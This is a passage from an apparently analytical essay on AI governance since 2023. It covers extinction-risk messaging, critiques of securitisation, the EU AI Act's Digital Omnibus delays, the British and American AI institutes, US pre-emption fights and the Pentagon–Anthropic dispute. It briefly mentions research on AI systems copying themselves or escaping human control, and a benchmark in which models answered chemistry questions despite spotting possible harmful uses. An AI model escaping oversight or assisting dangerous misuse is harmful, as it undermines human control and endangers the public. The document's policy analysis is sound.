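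This method forces respondents to choose, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's scales. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most age and political groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

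Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk. They believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they had no obvious wish to find that extinction messages fail. But they also advocate building a movement around jobs and children, and the result supports that plan. The study tested only three messages per theme, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health average, and a better sentence about extinction might have scored higher. The scores are also relative, so a message from the theme that came last of the six may still persuade some people.

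In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Google searches for "AI extinction" jumped when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, but soon fell back to very low levels. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are a crude guide to political demand.

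Together with the 70% who endorsed the sentence in 2023, this suggests that many Americans agree, when asked, that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority, but few think about it otherwise. The warnings have had much more effect on officials, who meet the experts in person. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and organised interests mostly decide the policy. An issue can thus become a priority for governments without becoming one for voters, which is awkward for one that might justify overriding other goals.

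### Who defines the danger

Cremer and Kemp had raised this problem from inside the field two years before the statements. Both worked at institutes that study existential risk, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They wrote that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group was deciding which dangers threatened humanity. By December 2021 a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI. Most researchers in the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

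Cremer and Kemp also thought that the group's values had influenced its definitions. Bostrom had defined an existential catastrophe to include any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. By that definition, a billion years of peaceful and equal life without much new technology is a catastrophe, as is nuclear annihilation. Most people would probably find this strange. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to study human extinction separately from theories about the ideal future.

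Cremer and Kemp were more afraid of the remedies. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by tightening their own control. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nuclear weapons led to deep military secrecy and to the president having sole authority to launch them. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the threat of extinction would give governments an even better excuse to tighten control. They cite an essay in which Bostrom considers a world where anyone might be able to build a devastating weapon. To prevent this, everybody might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored around the clock. Bostrom was describing what such a world might require, not proposing it for the present one, but the essay appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications.

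Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, take up the same worry using the theory of securitisation, in which leaders declare a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures. They respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed that security policy protect humanity instead of the nation state. Hobson and Corry object that the word "humanity" hides how unequally people create dangers and suffer from them. Also, because there is no world parliament, a few powerful states and their security experts would probably speak for humanity.

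They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is a specific, approaching danger, and an emergency response to it can end when the danger does. A risk is only a possibility of future harm. New risks can always be imagined, so measures against them could spread and never stop. AI fits the second description well, because nobody could say when a risk of superintelligent AI had ended, short of a permanent ban that everyone obeyed. Even with Covid-19, where cases eventually fell, Hungary kept its emergency powers for years.

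Hobson and Corry's short theoretical article doesn't show that warnings about existential risk have led to repression. The 2023 demands were also quite ordinary. Regulators, audits and liability rules are normal tools of government, so in the terms of securitisation theory the letter mostly asked for AI to be politicised. Cremer and Kemp had complained that leading researchers recommended more work on safe AI but rarely asked whether to stop or delay it, and the letter's signatories asked for a delay. The May statement warns of extinction rather than lost technological potential, so it avoids Cremer and Kemp's objection to Bostrom's definition. But neither text specifies who decides, and the heads of three companies, who helped declare the danger, would also supply much of the evidence about it.

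Cremer and Kemp propose letting ordinary people decide which risks are worth taking. They would put proposals before citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study and debate a question, and then seek the approval of a wider group of citizens. They expect citizens to be more cautious than governments about nuclear weapons and similar dangers. On this view, democracy also guards against harmful measures to reduce these risks, because people are unlikely to vote for measures that would ruin their own lives. An assembly takes months, so it could not decide whether to stop a model that is already causing harm, but it could decide in advance who may stop one and for how long.

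In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that supporters of faster AI development and some critics of AI's present harms narrow democratic choice, as do those who warn of extinction. They compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI without restraints, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present harms. They say that fear of extinction leads to central control, enthusiasm leads to no regulation, and some criticism of present harms leads to despair about reform. With only one text for each camp, the comparison is more an illustration than a finding, but it shows that opponents of regulation also use the importance of AI as a reason to cut debate short.

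### Can the two concerns help each other?

Supporters of the 2023 statements reply that people need not choose between addressing present and future dangers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that concern about one danger from AI generally leads to concern about others. The signatories of the pause letter named propaganda and job losses in the same paragraph as loss of control. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that governments had to confront extinction as well as misinformation and malicious use. But Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, whose paper on the harms of large language models is cited in the pause letter's first footnote, promptly published a statement rejecting the letter.

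The strongest version of the reply is that the same institutions can address both current harms and catastrophic risks. A regulator with the legal right to examine a model before its release can check it for bias and for whether it helps people make weapons. Liability rules, independent audits and whistleblower protections also serve both purposes. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over harm to children will produce such rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that it might instead produce little more than age limits for chatbots.

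Their plan also weakens the law's legitimacy. If campaigners whose main fear is extinction win votes by talking about children, voters may get a law whose most important purpose nobody explained to them. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, so they are not hiding it, but very few voters will read the paper. A campaign could avoid the problem by giving both reasons, even if one of them wins fewer signatures.

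On other questions the concerns conflict. People who fear loss of control often want a few companies or governments to keep the most capable models under guard. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what powerful people will do with AI, and their remedy often involves making the technology more widely available. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run and modify it. A law that bans this reduces the first danger and increases the second. Legislators could not resolve the conflict by spending more time on it. They would have to decide which danger is worse, and neither the pause letter nor the one-sentence statement gives them a way to do so.

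## AI regulators created after 2023

The alarm over AI in 2023 produced few binding laws but several new public bodies. The British and American governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the European Commission created an AI Office in January 2024. Downs would have expected all three to outlive the alarm. By early 2025, officials in London, Brussels and Washington were talking much more about competitiveness and security than about safety. All three bodies still exist in December 2026, though two have been renamed and only the AI Office can compel companies to act.

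### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the alarm about AI began and nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal borrowed heavily from product safety rules and sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. "High-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps the police assess evidence, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, much as a lift or a medical device has to pass safety checks. For ordinary chatbots, companies would mostly just have to tell people they were talking to a machine.

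ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme because it has no single use to classify. The same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a fraud. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025). The chapter nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that the developers of these models should regulate themselves, partly to protect their own young AI companies. After three days of talks that December, negotiators agreed that every developer would have to document its models. Developers of the largest models, in practice those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

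The EU AI Act came out of a policy window in Kingdon's sense, when legislators had a finished draft, the public was suddenly worried and politicians wanted a law before the European elections of June 2024. The Act also shows the drawback of using whatever proposal happens to be ready. Legislators responded to the surge of attention by attaching a short chapter on frontier AI to a law of 113 articles that mostly deals with other things. The older parts would probably have passed anyway, since the Council had agreed its position on them a week after ChatGPT came out.

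The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision before the AI Act passed, building it largely out of an existing directorate in its digital department. The office's powers, however, come from the Act, which lets it demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and, since August 2026, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

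In May 2024 the European Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff, but only one of the office's five units was for AI safety and another for regulation. The other three covered robotics, innovation policy and AI for social good. There is no clear public figure for how many of the staff can examine a frontier model. The office is also hard to compare with the British and American AI safety institutes because it is funded from the Commission's wider budget.

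### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations due in stages over three years. Most of the pressure to change it came from industry and from governments worried about growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, told the Commission in a competitiveness report that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules that September, and the French and German governments backed a one-year delay in November. The Trump administration also pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules. More than a hundred civil society groups asked the Commission to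 leave the Act alone. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

The companies also had a practical argument. The easiest way to prove that a high-risk system complies with the Act is to follow official technical standards, which didn't exist yet. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. A company that sold recruitment software would have had to obey the rules from August 2026 without an agreed way to show that it did.

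Industry experts do much of the work of writing these standards, so it is uncomfortable that late standards became a reason to delay the law. But the standards could have run late without anyone stalling on purpose, because standards bodies work by consensus and often take years, and the Commission had given them two.

The final text came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, notes how late this was. The table shows the changes.

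| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
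| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

Lawmakers delayed more of the EU AI Act than they cut. They took machinery out of its direct scope and let the Commission limit the Act where a sector's own law already has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. They also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates, but the final text fixes those dates. It also wanted to relieve companies of the duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the duty survived with small changes. The AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act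 Update* (2026).

Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same burden in December 2027. The sixteen-month delay is a real loss for anyone a recruitment program rejects in the meantime, although European data protection and discrimination law still applies.

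Companies had asked lawmakers to delay all of the Act's rules, but lawmakers delayed only those for high-risk uses. The rules for frontier models took effect on schedule, while the rules for hiring, credit and policing, which were the Act's original purpose, did not. The delay is a strong example for the view that a focus on frontier AI crowds out attention to everyday harms.

The missing standards account for part of this. Developers of general-purpose models didn't have official standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. They did have a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months with nearly a thousand participants. The Commission put a good deal of effort into organising that code. Meanwhile, it missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital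 Omnibus* describes them as still in draft in the summer of 2026. The Commission appears to have worked on frontier models first. But a code for a few dozen companies is much easier to write than guidelines for every employer, bank and police force in 27 countries, so the difference in timing is weak evidence that work on the code displaced work on the guidelines.

### Britain drops the word "safety"

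The British institute began as a taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, just after the international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. No act of parliament created it, and the government said it was not a regulator. It tests models before and after their release, using access that companies grant voluntarily.

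Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth, a possible conflict of interest because the institute tests Anthropic's models.

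Kyle promised that the institute's work wouldn't change, and it seems to have stayed mostly the same. The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether AI systems could copy themselves or escape human control, which is what people worried about in 2023. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient. The government explicitly gave up only one subject, bias, which is the one closest to the everyday uses of AI.

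By the summer of 2026 the institute had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million to give out in grants, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. There is some evidence that it does useful work with these resources. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in March 2026 that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), though a minister has an interest in saying so. The companies' own documents are better evidence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and its American counterpart with none. Transformer probably wants such bodies to grow, because its main funder, Coefficient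 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pays for a lot of work on AI risk, but anyone can check the documents.

Parliament has had a harder time getting the AI Security Institute's attention. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was investigating AI and jobs, asked the institute for a meeting. Almost two months later the institute offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee's chair complained to the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This may have been just a scheduling mistake. Still, the institute has no statutory basis, so it has no legal duty to report to Parliament every year as the Climate Change Committee does.

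### Three names for one American centre

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. The following spring, Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute. President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term, but the institute survived.

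The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to examine the dangers of AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The centre would keep testing models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with developers. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which meant helping to resist rules like the EU's.

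The second renaming mattered less. In the autumn of 2026 the administration began to call AI "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

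The centre's budget has barely changed. At $10 million a year, it is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan to the American side, bringing it to $15 million. Both ratios are roughly right, since the British institute's £66 million is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, which is nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

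Congress seems willing to spend somewhat more. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. In early November the centre was still operating on $10 million.

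CAISI had also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST head Arvind Raman became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

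In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA set up a classified process for testing what advanced models can do in cyber-attacks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had already cut CISA's staff by a third. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected to the secrecy. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that the centre's published findings helped American companies, for example by warning them about security flaws in models from the Chinese company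 DeepSeek.

The centre is still doing some public work. In November its web page listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the pause may have had exceptions for foreign models. NIST was also taking public comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. In October Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Models usually answered the questions even when they identified a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This work is useful, but developers are not obliged to act on it.

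The government can act against a model when it wants to. In 2026 it used existing Commerce Department powers to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the test results had little influence. The Associated Press later reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the office will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence, both of which it needs at its current size.

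### Does a statute protect a regulator?

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Commission decision, January 2024 | Government decision, November 2023 | Commerce Department decision, November 2023 |
| Powers in statute? | Yes, the AI Act | No | No |
| Staff | More than 140 planned in 2024, for all its work | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
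| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Can it compel companies? | Yes | No | No |
| Leadership or remit since 2024 | Larger enforcement role | New name, bias dropped | Two new names, no permanent director |

An executive decision created the AI Office, but a statute, the AI Act, gave it its powers. Because the rules were in a statute, weakening them took eight months, a published proposal and votes in both the Parliament and the Council, and industry got only part of what it wanted. The American administration stopped the centre from publishing by issuing an instruction, which the public learned about from a newspaper. Voters could follow the European decision and try to influence it, so it has more throughput legitimacy than the American one.

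But a statute doesn't supply money or people. The AI Act had legal force in all 27 member states while the standards were missing and some governments hadn't yet set up the authorities meant to enforce it. The British institute has no law behind it, but it is probably the most capable of the three at testing models. Its position is insecure because a prime minister who lost interest could close it without asking Parliament, though governments of both main parties have wanted it so far. Only one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in Britain, which may make it easier for ministers to support thorough testing.

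Three bodies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of national politics. The American centre might have been nearly as weak with a statute, since the Trump administration cut CISA's staff even though Congress created it by statute. A statute would at least have made it harder to quietly remove the centre's duties.

Downs's prediction holds so far, but this has not been a demanding test. The poverty office of the 1960s lasted seventeen years in one form or another, and these bodies are about three years old. Alarm about AI also returned in 2026, before people had much time to forget the institutes. Downs thought bodies left over from an alarm would continue the same work with less money, but the American centre, which still counts as a survivor, lost its name, some of its independence and part of its original purpose.

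None of the three clearly has the institutional capacity to regulate frontier AI. The AI Office has the legal power, and the British institute has the money and the people. The American centre has little beyond some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

### Hiring, credit and policing

There is little evidence on whether creating new AI regulators took money and expertise away from the regulators that deal with everyday uses of AI. A proper answer would require staff records from equality bodies, financial supervisors and data protection authorities, from before and after 2023, showing how many people with AI skills they had and where those people went. Only scattered budget figures are available, and most of them suggest that these bodies were neglected for other reasons.

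In February 2024 the British government announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which oversee everything from medicines to financial services, build up their knowledge of AI. The regulators had to share this sum, which was a tenth of what the government had announced for the frontier AI taskforce a year earlier. A Commons committee called it clearly insufficient. But it was new money, so frontier AI got more of the increase without reducing regulators' existing funding. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, including in cases involving algorithms, had been stuck at about £17 million a year since 2016, long before ministers started to worry about extinction from AI.

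The British institute says that its technical staff came from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. If so, few of them left jobs at other regulators, though some might have taken such jobs if the institute hadn't existed. The AI Office is more likely to have depleted other regulators, because the Commission built it partly from staff it already had and because 27 national authorities now need the same sort of lawyers and engineers it hired. It is unknown how many such people those authorities have lost or failed to hire.

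In the United States, diversion of money to the centre for frontier AI can't explain much of the damage to everyday regulators. The centre's $10 million equals around 2% of the budget of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination at work and has about $455 million. The serious damage came in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to lay off roughly nine in ten employees of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had been policing the algorithms that lenders use, and the employment commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring. Both decisions fit a general hostility to these agencies and their work, and the centre gained nothing from them.

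The narrowing is subtler in policing. The British institute's criminal misuse team studies how criminals use AI, for example to commit fraud or make child abuse images. It doesn't study police uses such as scanning faces in a crowd, which was one of the main concerns behind the original AI Act. The EU has banned some police uses of live facial recognition since February 2025, with exceptions. Its rules for most other police uses of AI now start in December 2027.

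## AI as a race between nations

The Trump officials who took "safety" out of the American institute's name still believed, like the signatories of the 2023 warnings, that AI would matter more than almost anything else governments deal with. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. These officials wanted companies to speed up because they feared that China would take the lead, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had wanted companies to slow down because they feared what AI might do.

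People who believe AI outranks everything else may want more rules or fewer, depending on which outcome they think is worst and how close the race is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a safety law would delay the American companies by one month. They would still be five months ahead, so even someone who cares only about winning could accept the law. If the lead were two weeks, the same law would put China in front. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others would then probably reject the law, provided they also think an untested American model is less dangerous than a Chinese one.

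The race is therefore a reason to oppose rules that slow down frontier models, at least while the lead is short. It is a very weak reason to oppose a state law on software that screens job applicants, which wouldn't delay frontier models. Yet in 2025 politicians cited it to oppose almost every kind of state AI law.

### How the race framing took hold

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American officials took notice, but for several years the race was mostly a supporting argument. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected, coding more than 4,100 paragraphs by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or geopolitics.

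Geopolitics came up in 37 of the 63 documents but was the dominant frame in only four. Innovation was dominant in 40 and ethics in 12, and the other seven had no dominant frame. Nearly every document mentioned ethics, often in the introduction, but had much less about it in the detailed proposals. Officials also tended to value ethics for what it could do for industry. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that people would be slower to adopt an AI system they suspected of bias.

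The policy documents gave the public a small role. Schiff found that 46 mentioned the public, but only 24 proposed a concrete way of involving it and 13 referred to public opinion. Plans for involving experts were much more specific and sometimes included timetables. American AI policy was thus already weak on input legitimacy before the race came to dominate it. Schiff coded the documents alone, and they come mainly from the executive branch, so they are weak evidence of what Congress thought.

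The more recent *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the race framing concentrated in particular institutions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Like Hobson and Corry, they separated threats from risks, counting talk of adversaries and military uses as a sign of threats and talk of regulation as a sign of risks. A report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Militarisation made up 10.7% of the themes they coded in that report, and regulation 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, militarisation made up 1.6% and regulation 20.3%.

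A national security commission will naturally write more about adversaries than a White House order on safety, so the contrast partly reflects their different tasks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also chose the texts themselves. They suspected that threat language was more common under Trump than under Biden, but thought they had too few examples to be sure. They classed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 as threat language, although it didn't ask for exceptional measures.

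The main change since then is that the threat version has won the president's support. In November 2024 another commission, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call".

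### Three attempts to override the states

Congress has passed very little law on AI, so most American rules come from the states. Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. Since 2025, Republican leaders and many technology companies have tried to use pre-emption against state AI laws, usually arguing that American companies can't beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules.

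In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, including a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly so that it could stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors objected.

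Before dawn on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise on a five-year ban had collapsed hours earlier and its supporters then voted with the majority. Still, the vote was recorded and followed weeks of public argument, which makes it the most open decision anyone has made about pre-emption.

By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text did not include it.

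Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. Trump justified this by writing that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions such as child safety.

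A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump could only threaten the states with lawsuits and lost funding. Even so, he took part of what Congress had refused to give him twice in six months. The public learned of the plan in November from a leaked draft. This process had much less throughput legitimacy than the Senate vote.

Trump's attempt to block state AI regulations also didn't work very well. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026) describes the court fight over Colorado's AI law, which has been the test case.

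In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, returned to the question with a more modest draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

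The draft improved on the 2025 moratorium because it had named sponsors from both parties, people could read it before anyone voted, and its override would expire. Trahan has since revised the bill, and in early December 2026 Transformer reported that none of the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. State laws therefore remain in force, and the federal government can oppose them only with lawsuits and money.

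### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration went much further against one company, Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

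That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law wouldn't protect people from them.

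On 24 February 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

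Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The 2023 pause letter, which called for more regulation, contains almost the same phrase.

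Hegseth had a point. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a democracy shouldn't depend on a supplier's contract terms to keep its army from spying on citizens. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Congress could have written both limits into law for every supplier, which would have been far better than having a company and a government department settle them by email. Instead, congressional committees received letters about the designation after it had been made.

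### What judges could check

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions within a month. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
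|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon cited | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the first designation | The second designation |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Evidence of a security risk | A "slim" record | "Ample support" |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

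In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin explained her ruling in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system. The Pentagon's whole case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated after both Trump's and Hegseth's posts. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But the company can't reach or alter a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's only remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

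Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required, such as showing that no less intrusive measure would work. Nothing in the record discussed any such measure. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own behaviour, which made her doubt that they really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, and by April officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

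In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the second designation. They found ample support for the Pentagon's view that using Claude was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, adds that they considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks of new technology.

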